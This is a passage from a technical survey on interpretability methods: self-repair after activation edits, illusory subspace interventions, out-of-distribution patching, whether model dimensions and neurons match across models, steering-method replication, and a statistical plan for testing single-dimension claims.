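*The Hydra Effect* measured both in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The experiment replaced the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward block at the last token with that block's output on other prompts. It then recorded how much each later block contributed to the logit of the word the intact model ranked first.

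After an edit to the middle layers, later blocks restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The response tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the loss explained 92 percent of the variance in the response. The response was smaller than the loss at every layer past the thirteenth, so it didn't fully repair the output. Early blocks had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the answer mainly through later blocks.

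The compensation came from two sources. In some cases another attention block took over. When layer 18 lost its attention output, the attention block of layer 20 contributed more than before. The other source was late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading word but lowered it by less after the edit. Suppose earlier blocks add 4 to that logit and the late ones take away half, which leaves 2. If an edit removes 2 of the 4, the late blocks take away only 1, which leaves 1. The direct effect is −2 and the total effect is −1, although no component has taken over the lost function.

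Researchers had earlier found similar backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favour networks with spare parts. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, so compensation can arise without it. Normalisation may also compensate slightly, because removing part of the state enlarges the rest in the next block's input.

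These experiments removed whole blocks, and the response to a change in one dimension may be weaker or stronger. It is easy to measure, however. Whatever an experimenter adds to a residual dimension stays in the stream unless a later block writes against it. So the direct effect of adding $\delta$ to dimension $i$ on the logit difference between tokens $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\delta\, g_i\,(u_{A,i} - u_{B,i})}{\sigma},$$

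where $g_i$ is the gain of the final normalisation, $u$ holds the output weights, and $\sigma$ keeps its unedited value. The total effect is simply what the experimenter measures. If the formula gives 0.5 and the measurement gives 0.1, the later layers have offset most of the edit, and the small result is weak evidence that the dimension is unimportant. If the formula gives 0.05 and the measurement gives 2, the edit works almost entirely through later layers.

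### How an edit can open an unused pathway

A large effect can mislead in a different way, because the edit may produce the expected answer by a route that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes in a number $x$, computes three hidden values and adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1:

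$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$ alone. The first value is disconnected because nothing uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but the output would change if it were nonzero.

Now run the network on 1 and copy in a value from a run on 5, along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$:

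1. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their components along $v$ are 0.71 and 3.54.
2. Copying the second component into the first run adds 2.83 times $v$, or (2, 2, 0).
3. The edited state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The edit makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 5, without changing $h_3$. It takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected value and passes it to the dormant value, which can change the output. Editing $h_1$ alone, or copying $h_2$ alone, would not have changed the output.

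The paper then looks for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. It uses a training procedure to search for the single direction that best conveys to the model which name came first. Copying the component along this direction from a sentence with the names in the other order should make the model favour the wrong name. The table gives the average reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one, where 100 percent would be a tie.

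| What the edit copied | Hidden units of the layer-8 feed-forward block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All values | −8% | 123.6% |

Editing one direction in the feed-forward block seems to have a large effect, but most of that effect disappears when the edit omits the part that the block's output weights ignore. Copying *all* the hidden values also copies the learned direction, yet it slightly favors the right name. The search found a direction with a stronger effect after random numbers had replaced the block's weights, so such a direction probably doesn't show what the trained block does.

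The direction in the residual stream passes both tests, which is encouraging for people who edit residual dimensions. The reason is that no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 was disconnected from all the later components. By contrast, a feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden space is disconnected from everything later. Every update to a token's state also passes through the residual stream, so information can't bypass the edit at that position.

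### The reply and the case of a fixed dimension

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see the supposed illusions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that a test that classifies them as illusions will also reject good explanations. They apply the test to $h_3$, the value that carries the number. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that copying along this remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ keeps only 20 percent of its effect and fails the test.

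That calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1, as the original experiments do, would make the failure worse, but rescaling removes the failure. The rescaled direction is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the edited state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so $h_3$ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. Because the toy network has only one output, it can't be used to check whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

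The original paper also concedes that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden space swaps the misleading direction with the true one. The case for an illusion therefore rests on the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues object that in GPT-2 the direction in the feed-forward block flipped the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. The counterargument is that several components carry the signal about name order, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer on its own. Both sides can be right, because the direction shifts the logits substantially but is still a poor candidate for what the model uses.

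A fixed dimension is less prone to this problem than a learned direction. The training procedure could mix a disconnected part with a dormant part in whatever proportion worked best. Someone who edits dimension 334 can't adjust the mixture, and picking the best of 2,304 dimensions allows far less freedom than fitting 2,304 weights. But a fixed dimension can still be dormant. In the toy network, $h_2$ is a single coordinate that plays no part in the computation, yet setting it to 2 changes the output by 4.

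The effect of an edit therefore depends heavily on its type. Copying in a dormant dimension's value from another ordinary prompt can't activate it, because the value is about the same on every prompt. Replacing the value with a large constant, or adding a large constant to it, can activate it. The same applies to setting a dimension to 50 when it varies between −1 and 1 on ordinary text.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

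Keeping a dimension within its usual range doesn't guarantee a natural state, because its new value may never occur together with the other dimensions' values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin, so it lies outside the disc even though both coordinates come from real states.

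One proof shows that swapping coordinates between natural states always gives another natural state only if each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. The only convex shapes that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. For other shapes, some swaps produce states outside the natural set, but the proof doesn't establish how far outside. If a dimension varies by 1 or 2 in a state of length 48, most swaps will move the state very little. The risk is greater where dimensions are large and closely linked.

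Their most relevant example for single dimensions is a layer that makes a decision by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4.$$

On natural inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal and cancel, so the decision depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$, and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and flips the decision to $y = -1$, just as it would if $h_2$ encoded the decision. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves $y$ at 1, which shows that $h_2$ does not encode it.

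Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Less exact cancellation may occur with massive activations, which late blocks cancel by writing values of opposite sign. If someone zeroes a massive activation and the late block still writes the opposing value, the residual stream is left with a huge value of the wrong sign. Reading the dimension after the last layer would show whether this has happened.

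Edits that add an average difference can go wrong in a similar way. In another of Grant and colleagues' small networks, adding the average difference between two classes to a state of the second class makes the network choose the first. But the score comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class. When they moved the edited state back among the natural states of the first class, the unit switched off and the edit no longer changed the network's choice.

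An unnatural state is harmless if the later weights don't pass the change on, because the later computation then stays the same. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. An edit can be good evidence that a dimension is *able* to change the output but poor evidence that it normally does. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produced states outside the natural range in Llama models, but they stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. In a simple synthetic task, however, learned directions worked less well on new classes when their edits strayed further from natural states, and the distance explained 73 percent of the variation.

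An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In another toy network, the edited state gives the intended answer when a number from the context is below 0.75, but switches to a third, unrelated answer above that. Without the edit, the switch happens only above 1. Testing only context values below 0.75 would not reveal this side effect, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an edit moves the state outside its natural range and repeating the edit in different contexts.

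## Whether a finding carries over to another model

The effect of an edit depends on what the later layers do with it, and those layers differ between models. A finding about dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B could carry over to another model in three ways. Dimension 334 might have the same role there, a different dimension might have that role, or no single dimension might match even though the model works in the same general way. As an example of the third, outliers favour frequent words in several models, although their number and indices differ.

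### Why separately trained models number their dimensions differently

The rotation argument gives no reason to expect dimension 334 to match between models, but it doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because trained models do have special dimensions. A simpler symmetry covers those too. An untrained model's outputs stay the same if entries 334 and 335 are swapped in the token embeddings, in the gains and in every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. Adam computes each weight's step from that weight's own gradients, so if the original and swapped models train on the same data, they remain swapped copies of each other. Any role that dimension 334 acquires in one model therefore goes to dimension 335 in the other. Both starting points were equally likely, because the starting weights are random draws. The same is true of any other reordering of the dimensions, so a role that settles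 in one dimension has a 1 in 2,304 chance of landing on number 334.

Two separately trained BERT-base models have the same number of outlier dimensions, but at different indices. In the standard model, the outliers are dimensions 308 and 381. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) examines a model from another training run, where the outliers are 218 and 674 at every saved checkpoint. From about step 80,000 of that run, removing dimension 218 clearly lowered accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while removing 674 alone did not.

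### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model's weights instead of a new random initialization, so dimension numbers should carry over. Sun and colleagues found that they do for massive activations, whose values and positions stayed largely the same after instruction tuning in LLaMA2 and Mistral models. The one exception was Mixtral-8x7B, where the massive activations disappeared from the line-break token.

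Massive activations can stay in the same dimensions through more than one round of training. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text, comes from Vicuna-1.5-7B, which comes from LLaMA2-7B. According to *See What You Are Told* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B's massive activations are still in dimensions 1415 and 2533. They appear there on some image tokens too, although LLaMA2-7B was not trained on images.

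The weights help explain this persistence. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to the feed-forward block of its second layer, whose output matrix has extreme weights for dimensions 1415 and 2533. To move the massive activations to other dimensions, fine-tuning would have to shrink these weights and build up equally extreme ones elsewhere, which would bring no benefit.

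In some encoders, the set of outlier dimensions varies more after fine-tuning. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) examines models fine-tuned on several tasks, using several random seeds. GPT-2's top three outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning. Across all tasks and seeds, GPT-2 had 8 distinct outlier dimensions and Pythia-70M had 4, while BERT had 62 and RoBERTa had 64. Some of RoBERTa's outliers appeared in every run, so fine-tuning seems to have added new outliers to a stable core. BERT's four most common outliers were also the four most common in DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it. DistilBERT started from a subset of BERT's layers, so this match doesn't show that independently trained models share outlier dimensions.

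These results make it likely that dimension 334, which Roh and colleagues studied in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, is also unusually large in the base model. There is less evidence about ordinary dimensions, but it also suggests that they carry over between the two versions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders trained on the base Gemma-2-2B to find directions that changed the chat version's behaviour. This would be unlikely to work if fine-tuning had reshuffled the dimensions.

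Editing the dimension with the same index in two models may not have the same effect. In GPT-2, fine-tuning lowered the average values of the outlier dimensions and increased their variance. Setting one of these dimensions to its average from before fine-tuning is therefore a different edit in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

### Neurons that match under another number

A dimension's counterpart in another model may have a different number, so finding it takes a search. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for matching feed-forward neurons under very favourable conditions, using five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's value on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

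With 98,304 candidates in each model, the best match can look good by luck. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them and looked for the best match again. Write $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ for the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ for the correlation with mixture $j$. The excess correlation is the average gap over the four other models:

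$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right).$$

The paper counts a neuron as universal if its excess is above 0.5, but acknowledges that no principle determines the threshold. Only 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent (the paper also gives the share as 1.23 percent). The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small. These two models are about the same size, so the difference between them doesn't fit the explanation that smaller models have more neurons in common.

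A neuron with a good match in one of the other four models usually had a good match in all of them. The remaining 95 to 99 percent of neurons may still take part in computations that all the models share, because a function that one neuron performs in one model can be spread over several neurons in another.

The universal neurons are usually easy to describe. They are rarely active and have large weights. Many respond to one particular word, and most of these are in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to medical texts, or to places in Canada.

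A high correlation shows that two neurons respond to the same texts, not that editing them has the same effect. To estimate each neuron's direct effect on the logits, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied its output weights by the model's output matrix. Many neurons in late layers act on one group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. In all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that raise the scores of such a group become more common after the middle layers, but neurons that lower them outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. The general arrangement therefore carries over even between model families, although very few individual neurons have a close match in models of the same design trained from different random seeds.

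One GPT2-medium model and GPT2-small each have a neuron with a similar effect, but the two neurons have different numbers and are in different layers. The GPT2-medium neuron, number 945 in layer 23, has very large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Setting it to a high value lengthens the state, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else and the model's probabilities become more even. In some cases, though, a higher value made the probabilities less even. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that fixing the value of neuron 945 doesn't prove that the model normally uses it to express uncertainty.

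Residual dimensions will probably match across models less often than neurons do, because a feed-forward block has a privileged basis by design. Outlier dimensions are the most likely exception. One could correlate the dimensions of two models in the same way, but if a dimension is large at the first token and small elsewhere, a good match would only show that both models have a massive activation at that token.

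Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a different seed can produce different features, according to Paulo and Belrose (2026), as cited in Che and Li's *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026). This is especially true of TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of features active at each token. If a feature from one model seems to be missing in another, the autoencoder may be the reason.

### Steering methods on up to 36 models

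Instead of looking for a matching unit, one can repeat a whole procedure on a new model and see whether it still works. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, did this for three methods, on up to 36 models from 14 families with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the methods edits a single dimension:

- DoLa leaves the state alone. It compares the final layer's token probabilities with those read off an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen in between.
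- A function vector is a direction. It sums the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten worked examples, and the experimenter adds it to the state on a prompt without examples.
- A task vector is a whole state. The experimenter takes it from a prompt with five worked examples and puts it in place of the state on a prompt without any.

The original DoLa paper covered only the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Even with the best-scoring DoLa settings for each model, the share of questions answered correctly rose in only two, Llama 7B (from 26 to 32 percent) and Pythia-6.9B (from 23 to 26). It didn't change in five models and fell in three, most of all in Qwen-2-72B (from 44 to 39). Even in Llama 7B, part of the published gain on another measure came from the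 original method of computing the scores.

The tests of the two vector methods used 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. The benchmark was the same model's accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model–task combinations in which the edit recovered more than a given share of that accuracy.

| Method | Over 50% recovered | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
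| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These figures overstate how well the methods work. For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, or about 2,000 settings in a 32-layer model, and kept the best result for each combination. With 50 test items per task, some of those best results will be due to chance.

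Settings often failed to carry over. In GPT-J, one of the models tested in the original study, function vectors gained little from using more than about ten heads. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for naming capitals had little effect until it used 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and results kept improving up to 512. Someone who copied the original setting would have reported that the method fails in Mistral, because finding that it works required trying many more heads.

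Instruction tuning also changed the results, even though it barely changes which dimensions are largest. Function vectors worked better on average in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, and task vectors worked worse.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the number of layers, the width of the state, the type of attention and other design features, but found no clear pattern. Gemma 2 9B was the only model they tested in which reading the early layers through the output matrix already gave the top token a probability of nearly 1. Google trained both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 2B to imitate a larger model's predictions. This is one reason to be cautious about generalising from the Gemma 2 models to others.

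### An entity-recognition feature in Gemma and Qwen

Ferrando and colleagues asked the base Gemma-2-2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they searched the sparse-autoencoder features at the last token of the entity's name for those that best separated known from unknown entities in all four categories.

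Adding a large multiple of the unknown-entity feature made the chat version decline almost every question about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. In a related test of the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", Ferrando and colleagues used randomly chosen features at the same strength as a control, and these had a slight effect. They saw a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

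In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (ICML workshop, 2026), Vicentino looked for the same thing in Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than ten times larger than Gemma-2-2B, comes from a different company and has had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. He tested how well the single best feature of a TopK autoencoder separated known from unknown entities across categories, and compared it with two baseline classifiers that read the whole state.

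| What separates known from unknown entities | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single feature, layer 31 | 0.814 | 0.731–0.898 |
| Logistic-regression probe, layer 32 | 0.887 | 0.823–0.941 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.859 | not given |

AUROC is the same as AUC, so guessing gives 0.5. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, which Vicentino compares with a peak around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma. He describes the feature's classification performance as statistically indistinguishable from that of the probes, so its advantage is that a person can interpret it.

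The first interval is about as wide as one would expect from 50 known and 50 unknown entities. The dictionary has about 67,000 features. If the same entities were used both to choose the feature and to score it, the best of that many meaningless features could reach an AUROC of about 0.75 by chance on so few entities. The single feature is therefore weaker evidence than its score suggests. The difference between averages was not picked from many candidates, so it is better evidence that Qwen's state distinguishes known from unknown entities.

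Vicentino next tested whether the feature could improve calibration, meaning that the model declines when it doesn't know the answer and responds when it does. Steering with the single feature had no effect on calibration. He then removed the top 200 features in his ranking, or 0.3 percent of the dictionary. The result differed from that of removing 200 random features by four to eight standard deviations, which looked like success.

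To find out what had changed, he had the language model Claude judge whether the answers were correct. On known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 percent and correct ones had fallen from 8 percent to none. The remaining responses, which presumably include refusals, had fallen from 30 to 23 percent, so the edit made the model answer more often. The unedited model was right only 8 percent of the time about entities it was supposed to know, which suggests that the questions were hard or that the "known" label didn't fit those entities well.

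Unless Vicentino chose random features about as active as the ones he tested, his control has the same weakness as Nguyen's, in which many of the random neurons do almost nothing at a given token. If 100 features are active at a token, a random 0.3 percent of the dictionary contains 0.3 of them on average, so removing it usually changes nothing. A large random set would include many active features, which may be why the difference from random features disappeared in earlier work he cites, where researchers removed much larger sets.

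The finding has limits in Gemma as well as in Qwen. Che and Li retested the original features in Gemma-2-2B's chat version and found that they have little influence at ordinary values. The features do separate known from unknown entities on held-out data, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. The published steering also still works, raising the share of unknown-entity questions the model declines to answer to 79 percent, from 33 percent. However, setting the unknown-entity feature near the top of its normal range, at the last token of the name, changed that share by only 1.5 points (interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it at the same token to the value that the published steering reaches, which is beyond anything seen on unedited text, raised the share by 12 points.

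A second test used games and other entities with both a common and a rare name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name. Copying the whole state from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. A similar edit to a direction for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects at ordinary values. The lack of improvement from single-feature steering in Qwen may therefore have little to do with the change of model.

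Che and Li also compared two models directly, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each, they defined a direction as the difference between the average states for known and unknown entities at layer 15, on the last token of the name. They paired each question about an unknown entity, which the model declines to answer more often, with one about a known entity. They copied the unknown entity's value along the direction into the known-entity question to test whether that value is enough to make the model decline. They also copied the known entity's value into the unknown-entity question to test whether declining depends on the original value. The table shows what share of the unedited difference in declining between the paired questions each edit transferred or removed.

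| Model | Unknown value into known question | Known value into unknown question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Layer 15 is proportionally a little deeper in Gemma, with 26 layers, than in Llama, with 32, and later layers in Llama may make up for the loss. Still, a direction that Che and Li built the same way and gave the same name has nearly opposite properties in the two models. Someone who ran only the test in the last column would conclude that the finding holds in Gemma but not in Llama, and someone who ran only the other test would conclude the reverse.

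## How to test a single-dimension claim on a small budget

Most of the errors in the experiments so far would have taken little work to catch. To show how, this section tests the claim that raising dimension $k$ at layer 12 makes a model more certain. The claim, the model and all results for dimension $k$ are invented. The model has 28 layers and 3,072 dimensions. Somebody searches every dimension at every layer and finds that raising dimension $k$ at layer 12 increases the lead of the most likely next token over the second most likely on all ten prompts in the search.

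### What a search finds by chance

The model has 28 × 3,072 = 86,016 combinations of layer and dimension. Even if none of them has a systematic effect on certainty, about 860 will pass a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

Requiring agreement across ten prompts is not much stricter. If the sign of each effect is a coip flip, the chance that a candidate's effect has the same sign on all ten prompts is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. We would therefore expect about 168 candidates to match dimension $k$'s consistency by chance. With 20 prompts, the expected number falls to 0.16.

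The candidates are also correlated, because a dimension holds much the same value at layer 12 as at layer 13. This doesn't change the expected numbers, but false positives will come in clusters, so finding the same effect at neighbouring layers doesn't confirm it.

The figure of 0.16 assumes 20 independent prompts. Suppose the experimenter makes them from four templates with five names each, and the sign of the effect depends only on the template. There are then four coin flips instead of 20, and 10,752 candidates pass. Real prompts fall somewhere in between. If $n$ prompts come in groups of $m$, and effects within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

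$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts when one averages the effects. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 prompts are worth about seven.

Results can depend very strongly on the sentence template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the connections that GPT-2 Small uses to make a verb agree with its subject, separately for each of 1,000 sentences. The templates fell into two groups. Sentences shared many connections with others in their group and almost none with sentences in the other group.

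### A plan and its cost

The plan below uses 40 search prompts, each with its own template, and 200 test prompts from 50 other templates. A run is one pass of one prompt through the model.

| Step | Purpose | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search on 40 prompts | Pick one candidate | 40, with gradients |
| Write down layer, position, size and measure | Rule out choosing the most flattering version later | 0 |
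| Repeat the search with shuffled labels | See how large an effect luck produces | 0 |
| Repeat the search in 20 untrained copies | Catch effects that need no training | 800, with gradients |
| Edit dimension $k$ on 200 new prompts | Estimate the effect | 400 |
| Edit 20 similar dimensions | See whether any such edit would do | 4,000 |
| Push along a direction, with and without dimension $k$ | See whether $k$ is only a part of it | 400 |
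| Try five more sizes, and the average value | Check both signs and whether the model needs $k$ | 1,200 |
| Check fluency and unrelated questions | Find side effects | 600 |
| Repeat everything on a second model | See whether the finding is peculiar to one model | 7,440 |

The total is about 15,000 runs. At ten short prompts a second, that takes roughly half an hour, though gradient runs are slower. Editing each of the 86,016 candidates on 40 prompts would take 3.4 million runs, or four days at the same speed.

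### Choosing on one set of prompts and testing on another

*How to use and interpret activation patching* distinguishes exploratory experiments, which generate hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test them. It recommends exploring with prompts that differ only slightly, because this helps narrow down what each component tracks, and confirming with a wide range of prompts. The first ten prompts for dimension $k$ were exploratory, even if the result was strong.

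Testing only one candidate on the new prompts, at the 5 percent level, keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. Without new prompts, the experimenter would have to correct for 86,016 tests, which would lower the threshold to about six in ten million. If ten candidates are tested on the new prompts, the threshold for each is 0.5 percent.

A gradient gives a rough estimate of every candidate's effect at once. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared exact effects with gradient estimates for the connections inside GPT-2 Small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often close to half the mean. For the gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. A gradient-based search will therefore miss some good candidates, but if it overrates dimension $k$, the real edits on the test prompts will show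 this.

The experimenter can also use the saved estimates to check how much the choice depends on the particular 40 prompts. She draws 40 prompts at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, ranks the candidates again, and repeats this 100 times. If dimension $k$ comes first in 90 of the rankings, the choice is stable, though a large outlier dimension could be just as stable. If it comes first in only 15, it is one of several roughly equal candidates.

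Méloux and colleagues did this for circuits, which are the sets of connections that a search picks out as important for a task. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Over three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. When they paraphrased the prompts, the overlap was about 0.8. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found overlaps near zero, but they compared circuits for single sentences, while Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before choosing a circuit.

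Suppose that raising dimension $k$ adds 0.60 logits to the lead on the search prompts and 0.30 on the test prompts. Some shrinkage is normal, because the search favours candidates whose effects on its own prompts were large by chance. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) resamples the prompts 1,000 times to compute an interval. To put an interval around the 0.30, the experimenter should instead resample whole templates, because the four prompts from one template are related. If the average effects of the 50 templates have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95 percent interval is about 0.16 to 0.44.

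### Fixing the layer, size and measure beforehand

Three token positions, five edit sizes and three measures give 45 versions of the test. If the versions were independent, there would be a 90 percent chance of at least one passing at the 5 percent level by luck. They overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5 percent. Writing down one version before using the test prompts removes this problem at no cost.

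"More certain" could mean that the model's first choice of token has a larger lead, that the whole probability distribution is more concentrated, or that the model writes "perhaps" less often. A reasonable main measure is the lead in logits of the unedited model's top-ranked token over its second. If dimension $k$ affects certainty rather than knowledge, raising it should also increase this lead when the top-ranked token is wrong, so about half of the test prompts should be ones the model gets wrong.

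Such choices can change which components look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the key words or by replacing them with similar words, and then restored parts of the original state. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward layers that seemed to hold facts had a peak effect two to five times higher with noise than with replaced words. In GPT-2 Small, with replaced words, they detected only one of two attention heads known to work against the right answer when they measured probability, but both when they measured the logit difference. With noise, one helpful head seemed harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend replacing words and measuring the logit difference.

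A good score doesn't show which search settings are right. On one task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of the same search method and got circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20 and 19 percent of prompts, respectively, but their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three connections.

### Running the search where there is nothing to find

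In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that work on neural networks produces similar false positives, and that researchers should check for them by running the same analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism.

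Shuffled labels are the cheapest version. For each search prompt, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which of the two leading tokens counts as the first choice. Swapping them reverses the sign of every candidate's effect on that prompt, so no new runs are necessary. The experimenter repeats the search on the shuffled data $B$ times and notes the largest effect each time. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the effect of dimension $k$ in the real search and $T_b$ is the largest effect in shuffled search $b$, then

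$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, and 999 shuffles take little longer. Search prompts that share a template must be swapped together. Four templates can be swapped in only 16 ways, which is too few for a $p$ below 0.05.

The other version repeats the search in copies of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with probes, using 100 randomised copies in each of three experiments.

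| What the probe predicted | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Far better at every layer | No significant difference at any layer |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Better | Better only in the middle layers |
| Locations of places, from Pythia-160M | Far better | Slightly better, and clearly so by the last layers |

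The Pythia copies kept the trained token embeddings, which already hold much of the information about places. The BERT results don't show that the other layers lack information about parts of speech either. Much of that information is available from the tokens themselves and remains after passing through random layers, so doing better than guessing is weak evidence of what training added.

An untrained copy is a weaker control for an edit than it was for these probes, because the large dimensions that most often mislead a search arise only during training. Its logits are also on a different scale, so the experimenter should divide each effect by its standard error before comparing them. A strong "certainty dimension" in an untrained copy would most likely mean that the code or the measure is faulty.

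Shuffling the labels tests whether dimension $k$ has a consistent effect, but it can't rule out an outlier that raises the lead just by rescaling the state, because that effect is consistent too.

### Comparing dimension $k$ with other edits

The next control is therefore 20 other dimensions at layer 12 with typical size and spread close to those of dimension $k$. Adding the same amount to each one separately, on all 200 test prompts, takes 4,000 runs, the largest item for a single model. If dimension $k$ has a larger effect than all 20, the formula above gives 1/21 again. If the typical size of dimension $k$ is too large for any other dimension to match, the fallback is to add a push of the same length in random directions, as in Srivastav's work on language.

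Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report controls of this kind for sparse-autoencoder features in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. They chose features that were active when Gemma-2-9B solved maths problems in English but not when it failed on the same problems in another language. They then added those features while the model worked in that language. The table gives the percentage of 311 problems the model solved.

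| Edit | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
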